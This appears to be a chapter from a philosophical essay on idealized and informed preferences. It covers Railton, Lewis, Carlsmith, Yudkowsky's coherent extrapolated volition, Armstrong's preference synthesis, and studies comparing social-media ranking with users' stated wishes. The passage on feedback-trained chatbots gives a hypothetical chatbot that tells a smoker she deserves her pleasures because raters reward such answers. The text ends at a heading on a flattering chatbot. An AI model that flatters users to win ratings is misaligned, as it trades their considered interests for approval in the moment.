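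Railton's adviser has a preference about what someone should want, which is something like an idealized metapreference. But she wouldn't necessarily tell Nadia to leave the packet in the drawer. An adviser who accepted the values in the earlier table would want Nadia to lose the craving. If Nadia couldn't lose it before bedtime, the adviser would want her to smoke tonight and see about the injection in the morning.

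### Lewis on desiring to desire

David Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, also relies on how people would respond in better conditions, but to explain values in general, not only one person's good. He defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He then has to say what valuing is and which conditions are ideal.

Lewis thinks that to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict may desire his drugged state and hate himself for it. He doesn't desire an ordinary sober afternoon, but he wishes he did, so Lewis says he values the sober afternoon and not the drug. Conditions for valuing something are ideal when the person has the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it, which means picturing vividly and in detail how it would be if it came about.

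Nadia should imagine several evenings without cigarettes to find out whether they are a value. She would think about what she does with her hands, when she goes indoors, and what it is like not to look forward to half past eight. If she still wishes she wanted evenings like that, her wish passes Lewis's test.

Watson would say that a desire to desire is still only a desire, but the test does remove some of the worst candidates. Bruckner's Kara wishes she preferred spending to saving, and she might stop wishing it if she carefully imagined having no savings. Frankfurt's physician is a harder case, because he wants to crave a drug that he doesn't value at all. Lewis would have to set aside desires like this one, which a person wants only as a means to something else, such as understanding patients. A man who wishes he were crueler might still wish it after imagining cruelty in full detail.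 Lewis admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different.

Railton similarly accepts that some people may be constituted so that they need rather unappetizing things to flourish. He thinks we can call those things immoral or ugly without denying that they are good for the people who need them.

### Whether one person can know every life

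An adviser who compares the lives open to someone has to know what each would be like. In the 1990s David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that no single person could know this. Suppose Nadia could join a strict religious community that knows little of the outside world. Its members' experience depends partly on never having known another life, so an informed Nadia who remembers other lives can't share it. Sobel considered letting her forget each life before she starts the next, and remember them all at the end. But she would then remember the secluded life as someone who has known all the others, and she may no longer be able to appreciate what she liked about it.

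Rosati's version is about personality. A timid person who goes climbing learns what climbing is like for a timid person. To know what it is like for a bold person, she would have to become bold, and then she might forget what timid people see in staying at home. An adviser who could fully appreciate every life open to Nadia would need traits that nobody can combine. If someone did combine them, she would be so unlike Nadia that Nadia could fairly ask why the adviser's opinion should settle anything.

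In a footnote, Railton suggests a way to answer such worries. We seem to know how people's desires would change if they learned one or two things. If Lonnie found out what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. We might work out what a fully informed Lonnie would want by adding up many such small changes, provided that the order in which he learned things made no difference, which Railton calls "a big 'if'".

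Nadia, however, only has to compare two lives that differ by ten minutes a day, and many former smokers have lived both. The objection is therefore much stronger against a theory of what makes a whole life best than against informed advice about cigarettes. It also has force when a choice would change someone a great deal, as in Paul's vampire example.

### How the facts are presented

Brandt held that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In 1988, David Velleman objected that people always take in facts in some form, such as words, pictures or statistics, and that the form affects what they want.

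In an example with invented figures, smoking a cigarette a day raises Nadia's chance of serious lung disease by the age of seventy from 10 in 100 to 13 in 100. Her doctor could truthfully say that smoking raises her risk by 30 percent, that it causes 3 extra cases per 100 smokers, or that 87 smokers in 100 stay well compared with 90 nonsmokers. He could also describe her pleasure as lasting ten minutes an evening or about 1,800 hours over thirty years. Nadia might want to quit after hearing one description of the risk and the pleasure but not after hearing another, even though both give the same facts.

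We could give the adviser every description and count only the desires that survive them all. This works well for the doctor's statistics. If Nadia loses her wish to stop as soon as she sees that "3 percent" and "3 in 100" describe the same risk, she probably shouldn't have trusted that wish much. It works less well for pictures, because she can look at a photograph of a diseased lung, but no photograph shows a 3 percent chance of one. An adviser who relies on vivid imagination, as Lewis's theory requires, may therefore give too much weight to whatever is easy to picture, while one who relies on statistics may never grasp how bad the disease is. Giving both advisers more facts won't settle how much each kind of presentation should count.

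### An adviser who doesn't care

Nadia's adviser could know everything about her and still be indifferent or even hostile to her. Sobel suggested that such an adviser might think of her actual self's life much as people think of life after severe brain damage. She might even think that her actual self would be better off dead.

Railton's theory has some protection against this. His adviser must say what she would want if she were to find herself in Nadia's place, so even a selfish adviser would have a reason to take the question seriously. But in another footnote Railton concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside the desires he now has about himself or about A. He compares this to how asking people about their preferences can change them, and concludes that we should use the method cautiously. The comparison is reassuring about small distortions, but less so about an adviser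 who finds Nadia's whole life contemptible.

Another remedy is to require that the adviser care about Nadia for her own sake. This seems to make the theory circular, since caring about someone is usually thought to include wanting what is good for her, and the theory was supposed to explain what is good for her. Stephen Darwall, who defines a person's welfare as what we should want for her if we care about her, replies that we can identify such concern without having a theory of welfare. He may be right, since most people can recognize a parent's concern for a sick child.

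Requiring this concern would also help when an adviser cares too much about other things. An informed Nadia might want her actual self to give up even a harmless cigarette out of loyalty to her brother. On Railton's account, giving it up would be good for her, though it looks more like a sacrifice. An adviser concerned only for Nadia's own sake would not ask her to give it up.

### Why idealize at all

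David Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why anyone who thinks desires make things valuable should care what people would desire under better conditions. He compares this with checking a watch's battery. We check it because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch with a weak battery may show the wrong time. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch would be right even when it ran slow, and nobody would need to check the battery to learn the time.

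In the same way, if Nadia's desires were a means of detecting what is good, it would make sense to correct her beliefs before consulting her desires. But many philosophers who use idealized preferences think nothing is good for her apart from what she desires. Enoch argues that they can't explain the idealization as a way of getting more accurate desires. If they add it only because people's actual desires give embarrassing results, they seem to rely on some other idea of what is good.

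Railton could say that his adviser does detect the facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances that make clear liquids good for him. But Railton would still need to explain why those facts, and not others, are facts about Lonnie's good. If he answers that they are the facts that would shape an informed Lonnie's wants, Enoch can ask again why those wants are the ones that matter.

Sobel's reply to Enoch is roughly that people want things as they really are, so false beliefs can keep them from getting what they want. Joe Carlsmith (2021) gives a useful example in *On the limits of idealized values*. Alfred wants to make his new puppy happy and takes it to the park, not knowing that the puppy is a simple robot that feels nothing. Correcting Alfred's belief helps him pursue a desire he already has, even if puppies' happiness matters only because somebody wants it. In *Idealizing Still Not Off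 the Hook*, Enoch continues to challenge philosophers who ground moral or other normative facts in people's responses but count only some of those responses.

The reply about false beliefs seems right for the cases it covers, but Carlsmith points out that philosophers usually want idealization to do more. In one of his examples, Betty is passionate about a cause but would drop it if she learned she was really trying to impress a friend. In another, Harriet would like a coworker to suffer but wishes she didn't want this. Harriet may know exactly what she would be getting. If we say her idealized self has no such desire, we are siding with one of her attitudes against another, not correcting a mistake about means. So Enoch's challenge has a good answer for Lonnie, who wants to feel better and is wrong about milk, but it is harder to answer for Nadia, who may know all about tobacco and still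 be divided.

### Two advisers for Nadia

Suppose we ask two versions of Nadia for advice. Both know every fact about tobacco and about her, and both reason without error.

The first version of Nadia is calm and has no craving, and she considers thirty years of evenings all at once. She knows how pleasant the cigarettes are, but only as one knows how much a friend enjoys opera. Needing something at half past eight every night seems to her a small loss of freedom. She wants the actual Nadia to take the injection.

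The second Nadia relives her evenings, including the craving, and also experiences some evenings after the injection, which turn out to be a little flat. She then relives the experiences that gave her each of her attitudes. Her dislike of her own smoking fades when she relives the years with the man who sneered at whatever she enjoyed. She knows the risk to her lungs and thinks it is worth taking. She wants the actual Nadia to keep her cigarette and stop minding it.

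Both idealizations are reasonable, and we can't apply them at once, because nobody can feel a craving and be free of it at the same time. One adviser could go through both in turn, but her advice might depend on which came last.

Carlsmith argues that this sort of disagreement may be common. In one of his examples, an altruist learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would convert her too, though it contains no falsehoods or bad logic. If full information includes reading it, her idealized self will be an egoist who believes that the book opened her eyes. But she may think now that it would only brainwash her. One test for brainwashing is whether the book would have converted her to any message, as a drug might. But people also become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing.

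Nadia might try to choose a procedure in several ways, and Carlsmith finds problems with each. She could look for one that is best whatever her own attitudes are. Full information is the most natural candidate, but her two advisers already have it, and adding calmness or vividness requires a value judgment of the kind discussed in the last section. A mind that really held all the facts might also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that his present self can't understand. He isn't sure he should prefer this to a world of happy puppies.

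Nadia could instead use the procedure she favors. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition does this in part, because it includes what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. But Nadia may be as divided about procedures as she is about smoking. Carlsmith also asks why her views about procedures should have authority over everything else she wants, which is close to the objection to the trumping view. Or she could use the procedure that an idealized Nadia would choose, but then we need to know how to idealize that Nadia. Requiring only that the idealized Nadia approve of the procedure that produced her would exclude very little, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paper clips might approve of the brainwashing.

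Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical version of a person has final authority over her. She can treat such versions as advisers, and in deciding which to trust she partly discovers and partly creates who she is. He still thinks some choices are better than others. Most of his plausible idealized selves would agree on a great deal, such as that he shouldn't spend his life eating bricks. Nadia's advisers would presumably both tell her not to smoke forty cigarettes a day.

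If the choice of adviser is partly up to Nadia, she may trust the calm adviser at breakfast and the other one on the balcony. But advisers can give reasons as well as verdicts, and Nadia can consider those reasons for herself. If the second adviser tells her that her dislike of smoking began with a man who sneered at her, she can try to remember whether that is true. She may then decide that this origin discredits the dislike, or that the man was right about cigarettes.

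## Coherent extrapolated volition and other ways to compute what people would want

Nadia can ignore an imaginary adviser, but she would have less room to disagree with a machine that worked out what she would want and acted on it. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed that a machine far more capable than any person should do roughly this for all of humanity. He called its aim coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

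### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A but his volition is to have box B, so somebody who hands him box A isn't really helping.

Yudkowsky describes the problem with handing Fred box A in four ways: Fred would be disappointed, he would predictably wish he had chosen differently, he only ever wanted "the box containing the diamond", and he would have asked for box B if he had known. All four support giving Fred box B. None of them is a reason to withhold Nadia's cigarette if she knows the facts, enjoys smoking it and never regrets it. If her volition is not to smoke, that has to be because of her metapreference.

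Knowing Fred's volition also doesn't tell a helper what to do about it. The helper could advise Fred, open the boxes, hand over box B, secretly move the diamond, or let Fred learn to be more careful. Yudkowsky thinks people are bad at extrapolating each other's volitions and too fond of interfering, so he believes a friend shouldn't go beyond what Fred would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should defer to him. On this view, Tomas should buy the cigarettes.

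Yudkowsky doesn't put the same limit on a very powerful machine, because literal obedience could be deadly. He imagines a genie that explains why Fred's wish is dangerous and then grants it because Fred insists. He sees little moral difference between giving Fred this genie and shooting him.

### The clauses of the definition

Yudkowsky defines CEV as what we would wish under certain conditions, which he states in a series of short clauses.

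| Clause | What it adds | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | Knowledge | Fred learns which box holds the diamond |
| "thought faster" | Reflection | A week's thought replaces an elaborate plan for reaching a banana with a simple one |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | Metapreferences about one's character | Fred wishes he didn't hate anyone |
| "had grown up farther together" | Reflection in company | People develop by talking to others, not alone in a padded cell |
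| "converges rather than diverges" | A limit on acting | The machine leaves open what humanity hasn't yet decided |
| "cohere rather than interfere" | A way to combine people | A strong wish of 10 percent can block a weak, confused wish of 60 percent |
| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Metapreferences about what to count | Fred may not want one of his desires included |
| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Metapreferences about the whole procedure | People may want to rewrite or replace it |

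The first two clauses resemble the full information and good reasoning that Railton gives his adviser. Yudkowsky explains the third with another example about Fred, who decides to kill Steve and says he wants to protect other people. The machine inspects Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and made up the other reason. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The machine predicts that his wish to be free of hatred would get stronger even after he stopped believing in celestial beings, and that he would be horrified by the murder if he hated less. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

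Yudkowsky suggests that if people could routinely modify themselves, we would think of this regret much as we think of Fred's regret about the box. But in this case, a Fred with more hatred might be delighted by the murder, and the machine ignores his preferences because the actual Fred doesn't wish to become him. So this clause gives a metapreference authority over a first-order desire, and anyone who shares Watson's doubts about second-order volitions will ask where that authority comes from.

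The post *Stanovich on CEV* discusses a passage in which the psychologist Keith Stanovich gives metapreferences a more modest role than Yudkowsky does. Stanovich says that a smoker's preference to prefer not smoking can become a motive that competes with his preference for smoking. That motive can still lose, whereas under Yudkowsky's clause, we first imagine the smoker as closer to the person he wishes to be, and then ask what he wants.

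The machine would also have to distinguish a real metapreference from a belief that it would be good to have one. If Nadia says she wishes she didn't want cigarettes only because sensible people say such things, then losing the craving wouldn't make her more the person she wished she were. Yudkowsky's machine could tell the difference better than an interviewer because it could examine her mind directly and predict, for instance, whether her wish would survive if she stopped caring what sensible people say. Its programmers would still have to decide how much weight to give a wish that failed this test.

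The clause about extrapolating as we wish seems circular, since the machine has to use Fred's desires to determine which of his desires to use. Yudkowsky answers that the machine starts with Fred as he is. It can work out what he would count as wisdom if he knew more, then what that wiser Fred would count as wisdom, and so on, but it can't begin with the wisest Fred and work backwards. This avoids the circle, but the result then depends on Fred's starting point and on the order of the steps. Yudkowsky would allow the machine to try a second order if the first produced nothing coherent.

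### When the wishes don't agree

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred wouldn't want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred as he is now. He would agree at once about the box, so that distance is short. At medium distance, he would need a long education before the wish seemed obvious, and at long distance, he couldn't understand it at all.

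As these measures rise, the machine should become less willing to act, especially to bring about a specific outcome. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our remote future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky says this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but is probably a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes we have. He later worried that such caution might make it too hard to correct the programmers' first design, and he made these rules optional.

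If the extrapolation is too chaotic, the machine leaves the question open and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down. Yudkowsky accepts that there may be nothing humanity wants in the relevant sense. He would let the programmers try a few other reasonable definitions of "want", but not search through many until one gave an answer they liked. In a remark quoted in the LessWrong wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he explains that "coherent" means the machine should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and keep acceptable options open elsewhere. The word doesn't imply that those wishes will agree.

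So CEV might not settle whether Nadia smokes tonight. But perhaps nearly everyone would want people to be able to lose cravings they don't want. A machine could then make something like her injection available and let her decide whether to take it.

Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect agreement on larger questions. Many disagreements depend on mistakes about facts, which the first clause removes. Hostile wishes also tend to cancel out, since each side in a feud wants the other to lose, while wishes for everyone to do well add up.

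Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI alignment, points out in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* (2014) that a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, a utilitarian and an extreme libertarian may behave much alike from day to day. Their ideologies matter more in large-scale decisions, which are the kind a very powerful machine would face. Extrapolation could therefore make people disagree more, even as it corrects their factual mistakes. We don't know which effect would be larger.

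Learning more can also split a concept. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Armstrong says that the old idea of temperature has two direct descendants, a quantity in physics and the study of how warm people feel. If "fairness" split in a similar way, two people could learn the same facts and extend the idea differently without either making a mistake.

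### The later version

Yudkowsky restated the proposal in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. In this version, a superintelligence would do what most existing humans would predictably want if they knew everything the AI knew, thought as fast as it did, considered all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had better self-control or more ability to change themselves.

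The last condition largely replaces the clause about the people we wished we were. But giving Nadia more self-control helps only if we know which part of her should be in control, and Arbital acknowledges that this is a further question.

The later version also reserves CEV for projects that are extremely confident they can give an AI a complicated goal, and it advises against trying CEV with the first very capable AI anyone builds. That AI should carry out some limited task, after which people could attempt CEV with a second one. The entry says that if advanced AI is twenty years away or less, CEV is mainly useful as something people can agree in advance to do later.

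Yudkowsky called his 2004 text on CEV obsolete in the text itself, explaining that he had confused the idea's use as an initial procedure for finding out what humanity wants with its use as a permanent arrangement for people to live under. He kept the first use, while warning that he might yet scrap the whole idea, so readers overstate the case when they say, as they sometimes do, that he disowned CEV almost as soon as he published it. The Arbital entry, which Yudkowsky and others last updated in August 2023, still presents CEV as the ideal goal for a superintelligence that people could align perfectly. In a note he added that year, however, he says it "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing", even with a long time to deliberate. He is doubting whether people could carry it out, not whether it would be a good goal.

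### Whose volition counts

Arbital proposes extrapolating the volition of every living human and giving each equal weight. The simplest reason is that the programmers have no special right to decide everyone's future. A practical reason is that if the first group to build such a machine could extrapolate only itself, every group would have a motive to be first. Rivals might instead settle on "everyone alive" because it is a simple rule.

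Yudkowsky defends the rule by asking what advice we would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building such a machine and sincerely feared making a mistake. They wouldn't accept advice to adopt our values, but we could advise them not to trust their present convictions and to ask what they and everyone else would want if they knew more. He thinks they would give us the same advice, so we should follow it ourselves. This is a good argument for people who already suspect they may be wrong, but it gives a confident fanatic no reason to accept the advice.

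Arbital compares people who disagree about values to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object to a machine with the other's number built in, but both could accept one that worked out the answer from evidence. The physicists can agree on a method because they both think there is one right number, but there is no such number for two people whose extrapolated wishes would differ. Arbital concedes that some people's wishes probably would differ after extrapolation, but replies that, before anyone knows the results, neither person has much of a case for extrapolating only his own.

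A commenter on Arbital doubts that people would naturally settle on equal weight. Others might propose weighting everyone by current influence, or including the dead, future generations or every creature we could extrapolate. The commenter adds that if the aim is to prevent conflict, it would make more sense to give each person enough influence to keep them from defecting. Equal weight greatly reduces the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. This is a strong objection to the claim that equal weight would prevent conflict, but equal weight could still be fairer.

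Animals are a harder case for Arbital. It says that if we ought to protect them, our extrapolated selves will discover this and protect them, whereas including animals directly might give power to some very strange volitions. Arbital admits that the same two points would support leaving out everyone except the people who built the machine, so it adds that animals aren't funding the project or deciding whether to allow it, and aren't likely to get angry at being left out.

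That explains why the builders need other people's consent more than they need a chimpanzee's, but not why the chimpanzee should count for less. Remote tribes who have never heard of AI can't object either, yet Arbital includes them, partly because ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead and partly because they will live in the future. Many animals will live in the future too. Under Arbital's proposal, a minority who cared strongly about animals could outweigh a majority who hardly cared, but this protects animals only if such a minority exists.

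Yudkowsky thinks people could later choose to have a machine serve each person's volition separately, but shouldn't start that way, because there would be no way to change the rules for how the separate volitions interact. He also worries that a machine that extrapolated only what was in a six-month-old's mind might turn the baby into something other than an adult human being, because the baby doesn't yet want to become one.

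Combining different people's preferences brings back the external preferences mentioned in the first section. Armstrong's post *Combining individual preference utility functions* considers adding up people's utilities, each weighted by its intensity. Armstrong notes that many people want others to share their religion or culture. If these wishes count in full, someone with many devout neighbors may lose influence over her own life.

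### Hostile majorities

Yudkowsky admits that a majority might be selfish even after extrapolation. He imagines a case in which 80 percent of people would accept a rule allowing anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them, since they would lose nothing by it. He refuses to prevent this by writing a bill of rights into the machine, because that would put the programmers in charge, and he expects he would get at least three of ten rights wrong.

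Yudkowsky instead suggests that a single person, the Last Judge, might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. This would help if the outcome were plainly monstrous. But he also points out that much about the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans of 1800, including marriages between black and white people. A judge could therefore mistake an improvement for a disaster and stop it.

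Arbital adds another check. The machine first extrapolates everyone's volition, then that of the people who contributed to the project. The extrapolated contributors can accept or reject the first result but not amend it. If they reject it, the machine extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of anyone that would ignore other people's wishes if it had unchecked power. The extrapolated contributors vote again, and a second rejection shuts the machine down. People whose wishes are left out can't easily complain, because by their own standards it would be fine to ignore other people. But the check relies on the contributors being kinder than the majority.

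Thomas Cederborg, who has written several critiques of CEV, found a worse problem with one way of combining people. In Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, delegates for different views bargain over what to do and can spend most of their influence on whatever matters most to them. In the original version, if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator. Suppose 99 percent of delegates would create a world that they all value at 1, and the other 1 percent would create a hell that everyone else values at −100. For the 99 percent, failing to agree is worth

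0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

An empty future is worth 0 to them, which is slightly better, so they should hand over the whole future if the 1 percent promise not to build hell. In his 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepts that this is reason enough not to start the bargaining from a random dictator. He adds that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

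A defender can choose a different starting point for the bargaining. If the machine did nothing when people failed to agree, the 1 percent could no longer threaten anyone with hell. But Cederborg's worry is more general. Serving humanity as a group is different from serving each person in it, and many people want to hurt particular others. A machine could therefore serve the group and still be terrible for someone the rest of the group hates. Unless the definition of CEV includes some protection for each person, the defender can't say that such an outcome would prove CEV had been built incorrectly.

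Some defenders think these fears exaggerate how bad people's extrapolated wishes would be. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, argues that fulfilling even a bad person's extrapolated wishes would probably be much better than an empty universe. He reasons that rulers commit many of their worst acts to stay in power, and would have less reason to commit them if they had nothing left to fear. Even cruel people usually have friends and want them to flourish. A man who hated Bob might torment him forever, but would be unlikely to fill galaxies with copies of Bob to torment. Habryka allows that some minds would do this, and he still wants CEV to represent people broadly.

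Several people who replied to him disagreed. Some think that people enjoy cruelty for its own sake and that many would still approve of it after reflection. Others doubt that a dictator would reflect much on his values even if he had unlimited time. One reply describes a man who realizes that reflection might end his hatred of Bob, so he arranges to reflect in a way that preserves it.

This last case is awkward for CEV because a metapreference supports the man's hatred. The clause about extrapolating as we wish requires the machine to respect his wishes about how to reflect, just as it respects the other Fred's wish to stop hating people. Yudkowsky could hope that other people's objections would outweigh this man's wishes, which might protect Bob if the machine extrapolates all of humanity, but not if it extrapolates the man alone. Habryka's optimism therefore depends on such people being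 rare.

### Two arguments in a different order

Even without cruelty or ignorance, one person may not have a single extrapolated volition. Suppose Nadia divides 10 points of concern equally between independence and enjoyment. She is going to hear two arguments, one that needing things makes a person less free, and another that small pleasures give structure to a day and need no apology. Each argument persuades her only if she already gives at least 5 points to the value it appeals to. If it persuades her, she moves 3 points to that value.

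If Nadia hears the argument about freedom first, she ends up with 8 points for independence and 2 for enjoyment, so the argument about small pleasures no longer persuades her, and she takes the injection. If she hears the argument about pleasures first, she ends up with 2 points for independence and 8 for enjoyment, so the argument about freedom doesn't persuade her, and she keeps her cigarette and stops minding it. In both cases she has heard and understood the same two arguments.

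People who discussed *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026) disagreed about how serious this is. One gave the example of somebody who dislikes beer. If he keeps drinking it, he will come to like it and be glad he persevered, but if he doesn't, he won't miss it. Both outcomes are stable, and only his history determines which he reaches.

Another replied that the order shouldn't matter to someone who updates properly. According to Bayes' rule, a person's odds after two pieces of evidence are

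odds afterwards = odds beforehand × r₁ × r₂

where each r measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports the claim, taking into account anything she already knows. If Nadia starts at even odds that one cigarette a day is harmful, and one study triples the odds while the other halves them, she ends at 3 to 2 whichever study she reads first. If she dismisses the second study merely because she has grown attached to the first, she should go back and reassess both.

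This reply works well for facts. It also works for many tastes, since a man may give up beer when he finds that he only wanted the company. But it is less clear that Nadia is estimating anything when she divides her concern between independence and enjoyment. If she reassesses the two arguments with 8 points on independence, she will again find the one about freedom persuasive.

Metapreferences can settle some cases like this. If Nadia already wishes she were more independent, the machine has a reason to favor the first order. If she dislikes the idea that her values could depend on accidental timing, the machine can try both orders and act only on what the two later Nadias agree on, such as not smoking forty cigarettes a day. She might also insist that a copy of her present self approve any large change in her values. Someone in the same discussion proposed this but worried that a cleverer,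 nastier later self might talk the copy into agreeing.

A metapreference for one order doesn't show that the order is right. If Nadia hears about small pleasures first, she may lose her wish to be more independent, and then she will think the machine was right to let her hear about them first. If the machine follows the wish she has today, it gives her present self special authority. That wish may also be the result of an earlier accident, such as having met the man who sneered at her pleasures before she met friends who shared them. Where she has no view, or has conflicting ones, Yudkowsky proposes leaving both options open, which is sensible for cigarettes, though it is impossible when a decision can't wait.

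### Armstrong's synthesis of preferences

Armstrong has since tried to work from the preferences people have now instead of predicting an ideal version of them. The Future of Life Institute, which interviewed him about his *Research Agenda v0.9*, says his plan would leave the AI to infer most of a person's preferences. People would supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining those preferences.

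The plan starts with partial preferences, the small comparisons people make when they imagine how something might go. Nadia imagines the balcony with and without a cigarette and finds the first nicer, but she isn't thinking about her lungs or next year. The AI would collect many such comparisons, including contradictory ones, and combine them into a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* does this for a simple imaginary agent whose preferences are contradictory and incomplete, and includes the agent's metapreferences in the same function.

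In a simplified example with invented numbers, Nadia's partial preferences favor smoking with a weight of 6 and abstaining with a weight of 4. Without metapreferences, the result favors smoking. Now suppose she also wants her liking for cigarettes to count for less. If the method reduces its weight by half, smoking gets 3 and the result favors abstaining. If the method reduces it by a quarter, smoking gets 4.5 and still wins. Her metapreference determines which way the AI should move the weight, but not how far. The method's designer has to decide that, and so has to take a side in a version of the dispute over how much a metapreference should count.

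Nadia might also object to the whole procedure, perhaps because she thinks no formula could capture what she cares about. Armstrong would include this objection among her metapreferences. But if it is only one consideration, others can outweigh it, and the procedure would then produce a formula despite her objection, which she could reasonably complain about. If it is decisive, the procedure produces nothing for her. Yudkowsky's version gives such objections more power in one way, because the machine replaces itself or shuts down if humanity's extrapolated wishes are against it. But Nadia's present objection would only be a starting point for the extrapolation.

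A defender of Armstrong could answer that a method can be useful without finding the one correct utility function. Suppose an AI proposed to end all human contact because people dislike pain and often cause it to one another. So many of our partial preferences count against this that almost any reasonable way of combining them would reject it. This reply is convincing about outcomes that nearly everyone would hate, which are the most important ones to avoid, but it doesn't help with Nadia's cigarette, where a small change in the method reverses the result.

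In a comment on Alex Flint's *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* (2022), one reader would rather give an AI feedback on whether it is learning people's values well than specify in advance what learning them well means. One reason is Armstrong's argument that behavior alone can't reveal what people value, a difficulty Nadia's smoking illustrated earlier. Feedback would let her say whether she stands by her smoking, and change her answer later.

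## Which of a user's preferences AI systems serve

AI systems learn from feedback, but mostly from clicks and quick ratings. Their developers rarely ask users which preferences they endorse on reflection. This practice affects far more people today than any plan for a superintelligence does.

A social media company could show Nadia thousands of posts and has to pick about ten for the top of her screen. Its ranking program chooses them by predicting what she will do with each post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's program predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet, repost it or linger on it for at least two minutes. This approach treats engagement as a revealed preference. If Nadia reads an infuriating thread to the end and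 then wishes she hadn't, the program records that she read it and selects more like it.

Companies that make chatbots rely more on ratings. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same question. A program called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the company trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A rating is closer to a judgment than a click is, because the rater has to decide which answer is better. But raters usually decide within a minute of reading an answer, before they have acted on its advice. Suppose Nadia asks a chatbot whether one cigarette a day matters, and it replies that she deserves her small pleasures. She might rate this reply highly while smoking and poorly the next morning, and the company will probably see only the first rating.

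### What people say they want from their feeds

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement matches what people say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and had them install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers separately collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

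If people engage with what they want to see, they should have liked the ranked tweets better than the recent ones. Milli and colleagues report that they did, but by only 0.06 standard deviations. Users liked the ranked political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, and the people who wrote the ranked ones expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking. A company that judged the ranking by time spent would have concluded that it suited users, including in politics, where they said it didn't.

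The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole, and people may overstate in a survey how much they want calmer reading. The result is still evidence against the idea that people's engagement shows what they would choose if asked.

The researchers also tried ranking by people's answers. They took the twenty or so tweets that each person had rated and put the ten they liked best in a new feed. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. It was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side, and less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties between equally liked tweets by favoring the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile to the other side without showing people more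 tweets from their own. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so we can't tell how ranking by stated preferences would work on a whole platform, but the results suggest that asking people what they want won't necessarily make them fairer to their opponents.

Like the phone limits, these answers are not metapreferences, since Nadia may want to see fewer angry tweets without minding that she enjoys them. An answer isn't necessarily a considered preference either, since someone answering questions about twenty tweets may think no more about each one than she does when she likes a tweet.

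A more recent audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared people's general values with their feeds on X (formerly Twitter). The researchers recruited 715 American users in the autumn of 2024. They compared the importance participants gave to values such as caring, tradition and conformity to rules with the values a language model found in the posts in their feeds. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation, participants' values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the ranking promoted. So people had chosen accounts that fitted their values fairly well, and the ranking then promoted the posts that fitted less well. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

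Replies may explain part of this. Participants tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less and, for Democrats, conflicted slightly with those values. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people often reply to object, this weighting would show them more of what they object to. Epstein and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested this explanation causally, and their data on participants' own engagement came from only 149 people. If they are right, a platform could do better by giving less weight to replies, without asking anyone to reflect.

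### A chatbot that flattered its users

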